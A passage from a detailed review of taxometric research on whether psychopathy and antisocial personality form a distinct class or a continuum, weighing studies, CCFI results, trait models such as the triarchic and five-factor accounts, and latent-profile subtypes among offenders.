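In *Evidence of a Taxon Underlying Serious Antisocial Behavior in Boys*, Skilling, Quinsey and Craig (2001) looked for the class in children. They studied 1,111 schoolboys in a large city in 1996, using three sets of items. The first resembled the diagnostic criteria for conduct disorder, a childhood pattern of aggression and rule-breaking. The second resembled the youth version of Hare's checklist. The third resembled a scale of childhood and adolescent problems based on the items linked to the class in 1994. They reported a distinct class of boys who had already committed serious antisocial acts.

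All the boys came from a community sample, so neither mental illness among prisoners nor a mix of convicts and other people could explain the result. But few schoolboys commit serious offences, and the resulting skew in scores could explain it. Guay and colleagues raised this objection and added that the researchers had weakened MAXCOV by needlessly reducing each item to two values.

Skilling, Quinsey and Craig also relied on a goodness-of-fit index, which measures how closely the taxonic model reproduces the observed covariances. Guay and colleagues noted that data from a continuum can score well above .90 on this index, just as data from a taxon can. They also gave little weight to agreement among estimates of the taxon's *base rate*, its share of the sample, because in simulations these estimates usually varied about as much for a taxon as for a continuum.

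The 2001 study was meant to support a claim about lifelong conduct, but it observed the boys at only one point in time. Skilling, Quinsey and Craig recognised this and called for studies that would follow boys into adulthood. Without such studies, nobody can tell whether the boys in the supposed class would remain antisocial or grow out of it.

A year later, Skilling, Harris and colleagues (2002) returned to adult offenders in *Identifying Persistently Antisocial Offenders Using the Hare Psychopathy Checklist*. They found a large association between PCL-R scores and the criteria for antisocial personality disorder in 74 men, then confirmed it in 684 men. In the larger sample, they reported a taxon underlying the antisocial personality criteria as well. They concluded that the two measures identified the same natural class, because the measures were closely related and predicted violence about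 equally well.

This was not an independent replication. Guay and colleagues describe the men as the same participants as in 1994, and Marcus and colleagues describe the samples as overlapping. The samples differ in size, 684 against 653, which suggests that some men were new, but the objections about file ratings and mixed groups still apply. The researchers also did not report the size of the differences in their MAMBAC curves or of the covariances in their MAXCOV curves, so readers could not judge whether the peaks were large enough to matter.

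Members of the group later found another apparent taxon. *Coercive and precocious sexuality as a fundamental aspect of psychopathy* (Harris, Rice and colleagues, 2007) examined 512 sex offenders using five variables that reflected early, frequent and coercive sex, a pattern the evolutionary theory predicts in psychopaths. It reported a natural discontinuity underlying this pattern. This is a better test of the theory than another analysis of the same checklist items would have been. But the class is defined by sexual conduct and the sample consisted entirely of sex offenders, so the study leaves open whether callousness has the same structure.

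### A rarer class among children and adolescents

Vasey, Kotov and colleagues (2005), in *The latent structure of psychopathy in youth*, thought earlier researchers had found a real taxon but given it the wrong name. Its features suggested life-course-persistent antisocial behaviour, which begins in childhood and continues into adult life. Psychopaths might form a second, rarer class, which the 2001 study could have missed because a community sample would contain so few of them. Vasey and colleagues therefore set out to include more children likely to belong to this second class.

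The researchers started with 283 boys and girls from middle schools and 43 children referred for severe emotional, behavioural or learning problems, then added 60 juvenile offenders, for a total of 386. The children and their parents completed separate versions of the Antisocial Process Screening Device, which covers callous-unemotional traits as well as impulsive and antisocial behaviour. MAXEIG suggested a taxon with an average base rate of .08, and L-Mode suggested one with a base rate of .04. The researchers also found evidence for the broader antisocial class elsewhere in their two studies.

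Guay and colleagues objected that the added offenders might have created the apparent taxon, as mixing students and prisoners can. The strongest results did come from data that combined community and clinical samples, and the researchers had no simulated curves showing what a continuum would look like in such a mixture.

The estimated classes are also very small. A base rate of .08 in this sample is about 31 children, and .04 is about 15, both well below the minimum of 50 that Ruscio and Wang recommend.

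Vasey and colleagues faced a difficulty, because a sample of ordinary schoolchildren might contain too few psychopaths to reveal a taxon, while adding offenders might create a false one. Researchers can avoid both problems by studying only young offenders, among whom high scores are more common. *Youth with psychopathy features are not a discrete class* reports a continuum among 489 delinquent boys who completed the same questionnaire. *Exploring the Taxometric Status of Psychopathy Among Youthful Offenders* (2011) reports the same result for 723 delinquent youths who completed two self-report measures of psychopathic traits.

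### Persistent offending and lack of concern

Even if the critics are wrong and the taxon that Harris, Rice and Quinsey reported is real, its members would be people who have behaved badly since childhood, not necessarily people who do not care about others. The items used as evidence for the taxon would tend to include a man who has stolen and fought since the age of ten because everyone around him did, even if he loves his children and feels guilty about hurting a friend. They would tend to leave out a swindler who feels nothing for anyone but has no criminal record.

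Antisocial personality disorder and psychopathy overlap too little to support the claim that they identify a single class. Marcus and colleagues found a correlation of .63 between measures of the two in male offenders, so the measures share about 40% of their variance. Psychologists distinguish between anxiety and depression, which are about as closely related. Remorselessness is the only main emotional or interpersonal feature of psychopathy that is also a criterion for antisocial personality disorder. Most prisoners with that diagnosis do not qualify as psychopaths on Hare's checklist, and Marcus and colleagues argue that some of these prisoners have simply adopted the norms of a deviant group.

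The children's questionnaire included callous-unemotional traits, so the rarer class that Vasey and colleagues reported comes closer to a type of person who lacks concern for others. It is also the result most vulnerable to the problem of mixed samples. The 1994 study found no taxon in Factor 1, but this is weak evidence that callousness is continuous. Its raters had to judge remorse and empathy from files that often contained little information about either, and poor measurement can hide a real class.

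## The studies that found a continuum

If raters' expectations created the class that Harris, Rice and Quinsey reported in 1994, it should disappear when people rate themselves. Marcus, John and Edens (2004), in *A taxometric analysis of psychopathic personality*, tested this by giving 309 jail and prison inmates a self-report questionnaire, the Psychopathic Personality Inventory. They ran three taxometric procedures, MAMBAC, MAXEIG and L-Mode, and none suggested a distinct class.

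The sample of 309 inmates was small for detecting a taxon. In the later study by Guay and colleagues, 19% of prisoners scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. A taxon of that size would have had about 59 members in this sample, barely more than the recommended minimum of 50. Response biases in questionnaires can also hide a real class, and psychopathic people may be especially likely to lie about themselves or lack insight.

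Guay and Knight had already reported a similar result at a 2003 conference, using 11 scales from a different questionnaire. Their sample combined 330 sex offenders, 155 other criminals and 93 people from the community. Mixing these groups could easily have produced a pseudo-taxon, but every procedure pointed to a continuum.

### Another look at the 1994 items

In *Psychopathic, Not Psychopath*, Edens and colleagues returned to the PCL-R and ran three analyses of ratings from 876 men in prison or court-ordered drug treatment. The first used the four facets. The second used the eight items that correlated most highly with the total score, which should have given a good chance of detecting a general psychopathy taxon. The third used the combination of items that had looked taxonic in 1994. They found no compelling evidence of a taxon in any of the three.

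The men came from a larger project that excluded anyone taking medication for active psychotic symptoms. This made the analysis less likely to detect a class related to schizophrenia, as the 1994 study may have done. But it also means that the two studies examined different populations, so a defender of the taxon could argue that Edens and colleagues tested the same items on the wrong sample.

In 2006, Marcus and colleagues used data from the same project to test whether antisocial personality disorder is a distinct class. This test matters because the reported taxon consisted mostly of early and persistent bad conduct. The team analysed interviews with 1,146 men, including the 876 from the psychopathy study. Fifteen of the 22 interview items concerned conduct in childhood or adolescence, such as bullying, setting fires and running away. If a class of lifelong offenders existed, these items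 should have helped to reveal it.

The data were unusually well suited to detecting a taxon. About 58% of the men met the criteria for the disorder, and taxometric procedures work best when the two groups are roughly equal in size. The rate was almost the same among prisoners (57.5%) and men in drug treatment (57.9%), so a difference between the two settings was unlikely to be mistaken for a taxon. Men with and without the diagnosis differed by an average of 1.33 standard deviations on the four main indicators. The indicators correlated at .39 in the whole sample but at only .18 and .13 within the two groups.

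The results nevertheless favoured a continuum by a wide margin. The four indicators gave fit values of .12 with MAMBAC and .17 with MAXEIG, on the same scale as the CCFI. Individual interview items gave .16 and .19. A questionnaire the men completed themselves gave .09 and .15, and an interviewer's expectations could not have affected those answers. This is strong evidence against a class of lifelong offenders, at least among men like these, but it should not count as a full replication of the psychopathy result because most of the men took part in both studies.

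### Guay and colleagues' 4,865 prisoners

Guay and colleagues assembled the largest sample of PCL-R ratings in this debate. They began with 5,408 men from 15 samples in British Columbia, Ontario, Québec, Wisconsin and North Carolina, then removed 543 whose ratings were missing items. One of the 15 was a representative sample of 1,640 men entering Canada's federal prisons. Raters had interviewed the men and read their files, so they had less need to guess about remorse or empathy than raters who worked from files alone.

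Of the remaining 4,865 men, the 927 who scored 30 or more served as the provisional taxon. For the main analysis, the team added up the items in each facet to get four indicators with many possible values, then ran MAMBAC, MAXEIG and L-Mode. They ran the same procedures on ten simulated taxonic samples and ten simulated dimensional ones. The real curves closely resembled the dimensional curves. The CCFI was .272 for MAMBAC and .265 for MAXEIG, well below the range that researchers usually treat as ambiguous.

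The estimates of how many men belonged to the supposed taxon also fitted a continuum better. MAMBAC put the share at 54% in the real data, 54% in the simulated dimensional data and 65% in the simulated taxonic data. MAXEIG put it at 66%, 62% and 43%, respectively. None of these estimates is close to 19%, the share used to build the taxonic simulations, which shows how unreliable such estimates can be. They are useful here only because those from the real data were nearly the same as those from the simulated continuum.

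Guay and colleagues then examined each facet and each of the two factors separately, using individual PCL-R items as indicators. They repeated all the analyses in six subsamples: men in maximum-, medium- and minimum-security prisons, African American men, white men, and the representative federal sample. Using two procedures in each subsample produced 12 values for every set of indicators. The table gives the values for the full sample, their averages, and the number of subsample values that leaned toward a taxon.

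| Indicators | MAMBAC | MAXEIG | Average | Subsample values above .50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four facets | .272 | .265 | .27 | 0 of 12 |
| Affective facet | .132 | .291 | .21 | 1 of 12 |
| Interpersonal facet | .220 | .194 | .21 | 0 of 12 |
| Lifestyle facet | .429 | .340 | .38 | 0 of 12 |
| Antisocial facet | .420 | .537 | .48 | 1 of 12 |
| Factor 1 | .407 | .424 | .42 | 6 of 12 |
| Factor 2 | .500 | .386 | .44 | 2 of 12 |

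The researchers concluded that psychopathy and its components were dimensional. They pointed out that no curve in the full sample had a taxonic peak, that nearly all the CCFI values were below .50, that the estimates of the taxon's size were inconsistent, and that dividing the sample made no difference. They acknowledged that the follow-up analyses did not closely match the typical pattern for either structure, but thought the evidence as a whole favoured a continuum.

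That conclusion is well supported for the four facets together, and for the affective and interpersonal facets. It is weaker for the antisocial facet, whose average of .48 is ambiguous by any of the usual rules. Researchers who draw no conclusion between .40 and .60 would also have to set aside the results for both factors. The .537 for the antisocial facet is too close to .50 to be evidence of a taxon, but it means this part of the study cannot refute Harris, Rice and Quinsey's claim about antisocial conduct. The 2006 study of antisocial personality disorder is much stronger evidence against that claim.

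The statement that dividing the sample made no difference does not hold for Factor 1. Six of its 12 subsample values were above .50, the highest being .606 and .604, and the average of all 12 was almost exactly .50. The .604 came from the maximum-security men and may be due to small numbers, since the two samples in that group had at most 232 men between them. But the other five values above .50 came from larger groups.

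These values look odd beside the results for the affective and interpersonal facets, which together contain the same eight items as Factor 1. Each facet looked clearly dimensional in the full sample, and combining two continua should not create a type. The scoring of the items probably doesn't explain the difference. Each item has only three possible scores, fewer than the recommended four, but the separate facet analyses had the same limitation. The estimates of the taxon's size offer a better clue. For Factor 1, MAXEIG gave an average of 52% in the real data, the simulated taxonic data and the simulated dimensional data. If the two simulations also produced similar curves, a CCFI near .50 would mean that the analysis could not distinguish a type from a continuum with these items, not that the trait was halfway between them.

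The most important result for Premise 1 is the one for the affective facet, which covers remorse, empathy, shallow emotion and responsibility. Its values of .132 and .291 are among the clearest in the study, and only one of its 12 subsample values, .543, was above .50. Guay and colleagues had better information about these traits than the 1994 raters did, and found that callousness among prisoners varied by degree.

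The choice of 30 as the boundary in the simulated taxonic data is open to question. A much rarer class, such as the most extreme 3% of prisoners, would have produced different curves, and the researchers did not test for one.

### Other measures and younger people

The psychologist Glenn Walters led many of the later studies. Cordeiro's Brazilian master's thesis, *Análise taxométrica da psicopatia em uma amostra comunitária* (2017), reviews the literature, including these studies. In 2007 Walters, Gray and colleagues analysed 2,250 male and female prisoners and forensic psychiatric patients, using the PCL-R and its shorter screening version. The average CCFI was .175. A year later Walters and colleagues gave Levenson's Self-Report Psychopathy scale to 1,972 male and female prisoners and obtained .179 with four procedures. The results are almost identical even though trained raters scored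 the participants in the first study and prisoners rated themselves in the second, so dishonest answers alone are unlikely to explain the continuum.

Walters, Marcus and Edens (2011) also tried to replicate the Penetanguishene group's 2007 study, which reported a taxon among sex offenders. According to Cordeiro, they asked for the original data several times without success, so they used PCL-R ratings of 503 other sex offenders. The average CCFI was .157, among the lowest in this literature. Without the original data, nobody can say whether the studies disagree because of the men, the choice of variables or the method of analysis.

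In 2014 Walters and colleagues combined checklist scores with brain scans that measured the volume and concentration of grey matter. They studied 254 male prisoners and 161 male adolescent offenders, and the results supported a continuum in both groups. This partly addresses the worry that ratings of behaviour are too far removed from the brain to reveal a biological class. But both samples were smaller than the recommended minimum of 300, and nobody knows whether grey matter would distinguish the members of a psychopathic taxon if one existed.

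Studies of young offenders also support a continuum. *Youth with psychopathy features are not a discrete class* analysed the 489 questionnaires already mentioned and ratings of 757 delinquent boys on the youth version of Hare's checklist. All three procedures supported a continuum with both measures. The 2011 study of 723 delinquent youths had an average CCFI of .30, and Walters obtained .278 in 2014 with 1,162 male delinquents.

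Fewer studies have separately tested the traits closest to a lack of concern for others. In 2017 Herpers and colleagues reported a continuum of callous-unemotional traits in 979 Dutch children and adolescents. They did not say which indicators they used or whether their data met the usual conditions, so the result is hard to judge.

Kliem, Krieg and colleagues tried to avoid these problems in *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* (2021). They used a representative survey of 3,878 ninth graders, who were about 15 on average and slightly more than half girls. The students rated how well statements about guilt, feelings and concern for others described them. Previous researchers had disagreed about how to group these statements, so Kliem and colleagues tried four groupings and analysed boys and girls both together and separately.

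They also used CCFI profiles, so the comparison did not depend on one provisional cutoff. The average values for the whole sample ran from .285 to .316. Boys' values ran from .313 to .376 and girls' from .248 to .359. All 12 results therefore favoured a continuum.

The data were less suitable than Kliem and colleagues suggest. They write that most of the differences between the provisional groups exceeded the required 1.25 standard deviations, but the averages in their table are 1.16 to 1.24 for the whole sample and only 1.03 to 1.12 for boys. The averages for girls, 1.31 to 1.37, meet the standard, and the girls' results were just as dimensional. But the provisional taxon included only 5.4% of the girls, or 108 people, well below the recommended 10%. None of the 12 analyses met every condition, though it would be surprising if different shortcomings had led them all to the same mistake.

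A taxon might also be too rare for this survey to detect. If 1% of adolescents belonged to it, the sample would contain about 39 of them, and the profiles did not test for any class smaller than 2.5%. The study is good evidence that the ordinary range of callousness has no break, but weaker evidence about the most callous 1% of students.

### The balance of the evidence

Cordeiro found 21 articles reporting 23 taxometric studies of psychopathy or antisocial personality disorder. She classes 15 as dimensional, six as categorical and two as ambiguous. Four of the categorical results came from the Penetanguishene group and its collaborators, and the other two came from Vasey and colleagues. Her table gives no CCFI for any of the six.

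She counts the study by Guay and colleagues as one of two ambiguous results, which seems to be a mistake. She gives their average CCFI as .429, which is the MAMBAC value for the lifestyle facet alone. Their 14 values for the full sample average .34, and the main analysis gave .27. Counting this study as dimensional brings the dimensional total to 16 of 23.

The other ambiguous result comes from Coid and Yang (2008), who used the screening version of the checklist with 638 adults from the general population. This is not surprising, because they did not use the CCFI and few people in a household survey are likely to have high scores.

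The table below lists the main studies that favoured a continuum. A dash means that neither the study's abstract nor Cordeiro's review gives a CCFI.

| Study | People | Measure | CCFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus and colleagues, 2004 | 309 inmates | Psychopathic Personality Inventory | – |
| *Psychopathic, Not Psychopath*, 2006 | 876 men in prison or drug treatment | PCL-R | – |
| Marcus and colleagues, 2006 | 1,146 men, including the 876 above | Interview and questionnaire for antisocial personality disorder | .09 to .19 |
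| Guay and colleagues, 2007 | 4,865 male prisoners | PCL-R | .27 for the four facets |
| Walters, Gray and colleagues, 2007 | 2,250 prisoners and forensic patients | PCL-R and screening version | .175 |
| *Youth with psychopathy features are not a discrete class*, 2007 | 757 and 489 delinquent boys | Youth checklist; questionnaire | – |
| Walters and colleagues, 2008 | 1,972 prisoners | Levenson's self-report scale | .179 |
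| Walters, Marcus and Edens, 2011 | 503 sex offenders | PCL-R | .157 |
| Kliem and colleagues, 2021 | 3,878 ninth graders | Questionnaire on callous-unemotional traits | .285 to .316 |

The number of studies exaggerates how many independent teams have reached the same conclusion. David Marcus and colleagues noted in 2006 that a single research team had produced all the published evidence for a taxon, while at least three groups had found a continuum. Yet each of the 15 studies that Cordeiro classes as dimensional has Marcus or Glenn Walters as an author. Guay and colleagues, Herpers and colleagues, Kliem and colleagues, and Cordeiro provide a more independent check. They worked in different countries, used several measures and all found a continuum.

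Most of these researchers also used simulation programs developed by John Ruscio. If the programs were biased against taxa, the studies' agreement would be weak evidence for a continuum. The test on 100,000 artificial samples counts against this, because half of those samples contained a taxon. The method has also favoured taxa in some real data, including studies of sexual orientation.

The change in method has had a large effect across personality research. By July 2018, psychologists had published 194 taxometric findings on personality, broadly defined. They reported a type in 60 (65%) of the 92 findings made without simulated comparison data. Of the 102 findings made with it, only four (4%) clearly favoured a type, and two of those concerned sexual orientation.

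Part of this gap could reflect which traits were studied, since researchers adopted the new method sooner for some traits than for others. But the gap is just as large for antisocial and psychopathic traits alone. All four findings without comparison data favoured a type. Of the 24 findings with comparison data, 22 were clearly dimensional and only one favoured a type.

The 2012 review, which covered mental disorders as well as personality, found a similar but smaller difference. Researchers reported types in about 57% of findings without the CCFI and 16% of findings with it. *Dimensions over categories*, a meta-analysis published in 2020, found about five dimensional results for every taxonic one among studies that used the CCFI. Types are therefore uncommon in psychology but not unknown, and the claim that psychopathy is one would need better evidence than a few early studies whose results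 later researchers could not reproduce.

The one clear exception among the 24 findings deserves some weight. Kerridge, Saha and Hasin (2014) reported a taxon for antisocial personality disorder in the general population, which most other researchers had not studied. In the closest comparison, Marcus, Ruscio and two colleagues (2008) studied 6,795 men and women recruited for research on the genetics of alcoholism and obtained an average CCFI of .30 for the same disorder. The two results conflict, possibly because the samples differed. Neither study measured the full range of callous and manipulative traits, so the exception supports the possibility of a class of persistent offenders more than that of a class of people without concern for others.

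### Who the studies cover

About 83% of the studies in Cordeiro's review used samples from prisons, forensic hospitals or other parts of the justice system. These are sensible places to look for a rare class, but a callous person who is careful, well off or lucky may never be arrested. Such people could differ from psychopathic prisoners in ways that these samples would not show.

Prison studies could also miss a break that separates most offenders from everyone else, because the scores would form a continuum if nearly all the prisoners in a sample were on the same side of it. Such a one-sided sample is unlikely in the study by Guay and colleagues. Scores there varied so widely that hundreds of the men must have had quite low ones, and the researchers found no break between these men and the rest.

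Men make up most of the samples, but Walters's studies and the German survey also included women. In 2018, Guay and Knight returned to the question with Ruscio and Hare in a study of psychopathy in women, and the evidence again favoured a continuum. Every sample Cordeiro had found came from North America or Europe, so she recruited members of the general public in Brazil and gave them several questionnaires, including measures of callousness, impulsivity and self-control. The results favoured a continuum for each questionnaire and for all of them together.

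The studies share instruments as well as populations. Most use one of Hare's checklists or a questionnaire derived from them, so a flaw in how these measures define psychopathy would affect many results at once. Such a flaw could not explain the disagreement with Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who also used Hare's checklist, but it could mean that both sides have been looking for a class using the wrong set of traits.

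The evidence for a continuum is strongest for prisoners with high scores and for ordinary adolescents, and weakest for the few people outside prison who might have no concern for others at all. A sample of the general public would need about 5,000 people to include 50 members of a taxon that made up 1% of the population. None of the studies in the table combined a sample that large with interviews about remorse and empathy.

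## The separate traits within psychopathy and the proposed subtypes

Two people can have the same PCL-R total but different mixes of traits, just as two decathletes can finish level even though one is a sprinter and the other a thrower. The taxometric studies mostly found no natural break in psychopathic traits, but a continuum can have several dimensions, and a person can be high on one and ordinary on the others.

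### Two men with the same total

Suppose that two prisoners, Adam and Ben, both have a PCL-R total of 22, which is about the average that Guay and colleagues found.

| Part of the PCL-R | Maximum | Adam | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal facet | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Affective facet | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Lifestyle facet | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Antisocial facet | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Two separate items | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 22 | 22 |

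Adam persuades elderly people to hand over their savings and feels nothing for them afterwards. He plans carefully and has few convictions. Ben gets into fights, walks out of jobs and breaks his parole. Both of his affective points come from blaming his friends for his offences, but he worries about his sister and feels guilty when he lets her down.

Differences this large are less common among men with high totals, because a man must score high on most items to reach a high total. Graupman, Miller and Kosson (2025), in *Comparing Psychopathy Subgroups Based on Restricted and Unrestricted Offender Samples*, studied 1,438 men in an Illinois county jail. The 574 who scored 27 or more averaged 6.4 of the 8 affective points, with a standard deviation of 1.2. A high total is therefore a fair sign that a man is callous, but men with middling totals can have almost any degree of callousness.

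### Three accounts of the traits

The PCL-R's four facets are the most familiar way to divide psychopathy. They correlate moderately with one another, partly because Hare designed the checklist to measure a single condition.

In 2009 the psychologist Christopher Patrick and two colleagues proposed the *triarchic model*, which divides psychopathy into three traits. *Boldness* combines social dominance, calm under pressure and a taste for adventure. *Meanness* combines lack of empathy, weak attachment to other people, exploitation and cruelty. *Disinhibition* covers impulsiveness, irresponsibility and hostility. Patrick (2010) explains in *Operationalizing the Triarchic Conceptualization of Psychopathy* that the model was meant to reconcile two older accounts of psychopathy. Cleckley's patients seemed confident and well adjusted, and he saw the harm they did as a by-product of their shallowness.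 Some of his contemporaries, who worked with criminals, considered coldness and viciousness central.

In Patrick's data, boldness was most closely related to the interpersonal facet, meanness to the affective facet, and disinhibition to the lifestyle facet. All three contributed separately to the antisocial facet, so a long criminal record is a poor guide to which trait a man has. Meanness correlated at about .4 with disinhibition and .2 with boldness, while boldness and disinhibition were almost unrelated. *As Far as the Eye Can See*, a study of how pupils respond to emotional material, found stronger correlations for meanness (.53 with disinhibition and .43 with boldness) but also found no reliable link between boldness and disinhibition.

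Of the three traits, meanness comes closest to callousness, but it mixes indifference to suffering, which is the absence of a motive, with enjoyment of causing it, which is a motive of its own. Someone with either can score high. The meta-analysis *The Relation Between Psychopathy and Sexual Aggression* also acknowledges some doubt about whether the questionnaire's items group into the three intended traits.

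The five-factor account describes psychopaths with the same five broad traits that psychologists use for everyone, without adding any special ones. On this account, psychopathy is mainly low agreeableness, with parts of low conscientiousness. *Psychopathy Deconstructed and Reconstructed* (Lilienfeld, Watts and colleagues, 2015) combined the studies that had compared ratings on Hare's checklists with people's own reports of their personality. The correlations for the total score come from ten studies of 1,827 people, and those for the two facets come from only three studies.

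| Trait | Total | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Interpersonal facet | Affective facet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | −.32 | −.31 | −.35 | −.12 | −.24 |
| Conscientiousness | −.14 | .01 | −.27 | .15 | .00 |
| Extraversion | .02 | .13 | .01 | .25 | .04 |
| Neuroticism | .06 | .08 | .15 | −.20 | −.01 |
| Openness | .01 | .05 | .05 | .18 | .00 |

Both factors are associated with low agreeableness, but only Factor 2 is associated with low conscientiousness. The total score has almost no correlation with extraversion, which hides the fact that men with high interpersonal scores tend to be extraverted.

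The affective facet correlates only with agreeableness, and that correlation accounts for only about 6% of the differences among people. Comparing raters' judgements with self-reports probably weakens it. When 290 undergraduates rated themselves on both traits, callousness and agreeableness correlated at −.64. But agreeableness also includes modesty and compliance, so an arrogant, argumentative person can score low on it and still care a great deal about others. Lilienfeld and colleagues add that standard personality questionnaires predict coldheartedness (a lack of guilt, empathy and love) rather poorly, which fits a complaint that they neglect closeness to other people. The five-factor account therefore seems to describe hostile and reckless people better than people who don't care about others.

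### A configuration of traits or a single syndrome

Lilienfeld and colleagues conclude that psychopathy is a *configuration* of traits that can occur separately. Boldness on its own may be useful. When experts and biographers rated the personalities of 42 American presidents, those who scored higher on a trait close to boldness also had better ratings for leadership and crisis management. The same trait might make a callous and impulsive man more dangerous, because he would charm people and not fear being caught.

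On the rival view, psychopathy is a unified syndrome whose features rise and fall together, with callousness at its centre. Different researchers have argued for each part of this view. Many who use Hare's checklists treat psychopathy as one overall dimension above four correlated facets, and *Validating a Four-Factor Model of Psychopathic Personality from the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure* defends the four-facet model because it fits data from many instruments and populations. Donald Lynam and his colleagues argue that low agreeableness connects the cold and antisocial parts of psychopathy. Patrick's position overlaps with theirs, since he attributes most of the correlation between Factor 1 and Factor 2 to meanness.

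Much of the disagreement is about boldness. The Psychopathic Personality Inventory, which Lilienfeld helped to write, has one broad dimension for boldness, called fearless dominance, and another for self-centred impulsivity. The two correlate at only about .15, far too weakly for parts of a single syndrome. Neuroticism correlates negatively with fearless dominance (−.50) and positively with self-centred impulsivity (.30). Lynam and Joshua Miller reply that boldness isn't an important feature of psychopathy. Without it, the remaining traits look much more unified.

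Correlations can't show which side is right, because each questionnaire's writers chose items that fit their own view of psychopathy. Finding a general factor in the ratings doesn't help much either. Patrick, Hicks and colleagues (2007) proposed a *bifactor* model of the PCL-R, in which an item reflects both a general factor and a narrower one, as an alternative to placing a single psychopathy dimension above the facets. In either model, the general factor summarises what the items have in common. One cause could produce it, but so could several causes that each affect a few overlapping traits.

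A more informative test would look at how the traits combine. If psychopathy is a configuration of traits, boldness might do little harm in a kind person and a lot in a callous one, so the combination of boldness and callousness should predict exploitation better than the sum of the two does. Lilienfeld and colleagues report that some studies have found such interactions and others have not. For now, there is good evidence that the traits are separable. The case that callousness is central is narrower, because callousness links the cold and reckless parts of psychopathy but has a weaker connection with boldness.

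### Primary and secondary psychopathy

Benjamin Karpman, an American psychiatrist, argued in 1941 that there were two clinical types of psychopath. *Primary* psychopaths had no other condition that could explain their behaviour, and only they were incapable of love and guilt. *Secondary* psychopaths behaved about as badly, but because of another problem, such as anxiety or a mood disorder, and they could still feel guilt, empathy and loyalty.

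He later divided primary psychopaths into an aggressive, predatory group and a passive, parasitic group who lived off others and turned violent only when they had to. In 2007, Hugues Hervé combined this with several similar schemes and proposed a manipulative type, an explosive type and a prototypical type with high levels of every psychopathic trait.

Karpman defined secondary psychopathy by the origin of the behaviour, but others, following Mealey, have since defined it by high Factor 2 scores and lower Factor 1 scores. People who meet one definition may not meet the other. For example, an anxious man may be extremely callous, and a calm man may be impulsive but fond of his family.

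### Clusters and profiles among offenders

Hicks, Markon and colleagues (2004), in *Identifying Psychopathy Subtypes on the Basis of Personality Structure*, looked for types among 96 male prisoners who qualified as psychopaths on the PCL-R. They gave the men a general personality questionnaire and used a clustering program to group them by their answers. Two clusters fitted best, one emotionally stable and one aggressive. The emotionally stable men reacted little to stress and scored high on agency, or assertive pursuit of goals. The aggressive men had strong negative emotions, weak self-restraint and little closeness to other people. *Personality Constellations in Incarcerated Men Who Scored High on Psychopathy* gives the cluster sizes as 30 and 66.

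These clusters roughly resemble Karpman's primary and secondary types, and *Identifying subtypes of criminal psychopaths* (Swogger and Kosson, 2007) reported a similar division in an independent sample. However, Karpman thought secondary psychopaths could love and be loyal, while in the study by Hicks and colleagues the aggressive men stood out for their lack of closeness to others.

Graupman and colleagues sorted the men in the Illinois jail by their four facet scores, using latent profile analysis. In the full sample of 1,438 they found four profiles:

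- 631 men with moderate scores on every facet
- 330 "general offenders" with low scores on every facet
- 293 "prototypical" psychopaths with high scores on every facet
- 184 "callous-conning" men with high interpersonal and affective scores but roughly average antisocial scores

Lehmann, Neumann and colleagues (2019), in *A Latent Profile Analysis of Violent Offenders Based on PCL-R Factor Scores*, also found four classes among 215 violent offenders in Berlin, including prototypical and callous-conning groups.

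When Graupman and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 574 men who scored 27 or more, they found three profiles. Manipulative men had relatively few antisocial traits, explosive men had many antisocial traits and high affective scores, and antisocial-lifestyle men had the lowest interpersonal and affective scores. In *Variants of Psychopathy in Adult Male Offenders* (2015), Andreas Mokros and colleagues had found three similar profiles, labelled manipulative, aggressive and sociopathic, among 1,451 high-scoring offenders.

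The groups therefore recur from study to study, but people who share a group in one analysis do not always share one in another. The table shows which groups the 574 men in the Illinois jail fell into when the researchers removed everyone with lower scores.

| Profile in the full sample | Manipulative | Antisocial-lifestyle | Explosive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 35 | 98 | 10 |
| Prototypical | 52 | 114 | 127 |
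| Callous-conning | 135 | 0 | 3 |

Nearly all the callous-conning men stayed together, but the prototypical group, which comes closest to the popular idea of a psychopath, split into three. Graupman and colleagues suggest that the prototypical group may not be a true variant of psychopathy and may appear only when a sample includes people with low scores. The antisocial-lifestyle group is also uncertain, because Mokros and colleagues found that its equivalent disappeared when they raised the cutoff from 27 to 30.

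Even within one analysis, group membership was often uncertain. Men assigned to the explosive group had an average probability of only 65% of belonging to it, while researchers usually want at least 75%. The ratings were also noisiest on the affective facet, the trait that matters most for this question. Among the high scorers, agreement between raters was .45 on that facet, compared with .81 on the antisocial facet.

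The groups also depend on the measurements used to sort people. Studies that include anxiety or other negative emotions commonly find a secondary group, while those that use only PCL-R facets often do not. Findings also conflict on whether men with high scores on every facet are unusually calm. A 2016 study found that these men were less anxious than other offenders, but those in the Illinois jail reported more negative emotion than the callous-conning men did.

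### How a continuum produces subtypes

Latent profile analysis can split a continuum into levels, but it can also produce groups that seem to differ in kind. Suppose that callousness and antisocial conduct both vary smoothly, and a researcher divides people at the average of each. This creates four groups: people high on both, people low on both, people high only on callousness, and people high only on antisocial conduct. These closely resemble the prototypical, general, callous-conning and sociopathic groups that researchers repeatedly find, even though there are no gaps between the groups in this example. Latent profile analysis draws boundaries less crudely, but it can also divide a single continuous distribution into several overlapping groups.

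Selecting only high scorers lowers the correlation between the two traits. Suppose the traits follow bell curves and correlate at .5 across a whole jail. If researchers keep the two-fifths of men with the highest sum of the two, which is about the share that a cutoff of 27 kept in Illinois, the correlation among those men falls to roughly zero. If the traits were unrelated across the whole jail, they would correlate at about −.5 in the selected group. A man who is low on one trait stays in the sample only if he scores high enough on the other, so high scorers will tend to look like either cold manipulators or hot-headed criminals even if the whole population forms a smooth continuum.

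The shape of the score distribution can also create groups. In the full Illinois sample, the antisocial scores of the prototypical men had a standard deviation of only .12, against .56 to .74 in the other groups, on a scale where the whole sample's standard deviation is 1. This narrow spread suggests that many of these men were bunched near the top of the scale, and such bunching can cause a program that fits bell curves to add a group. The number of groups also depended on whether the model let the facets correlate within each group. The researchers settled on four groups using a model without such correlations. The best model with freely correlated facets had two groups, though it fitted the data less well than the four-group model.

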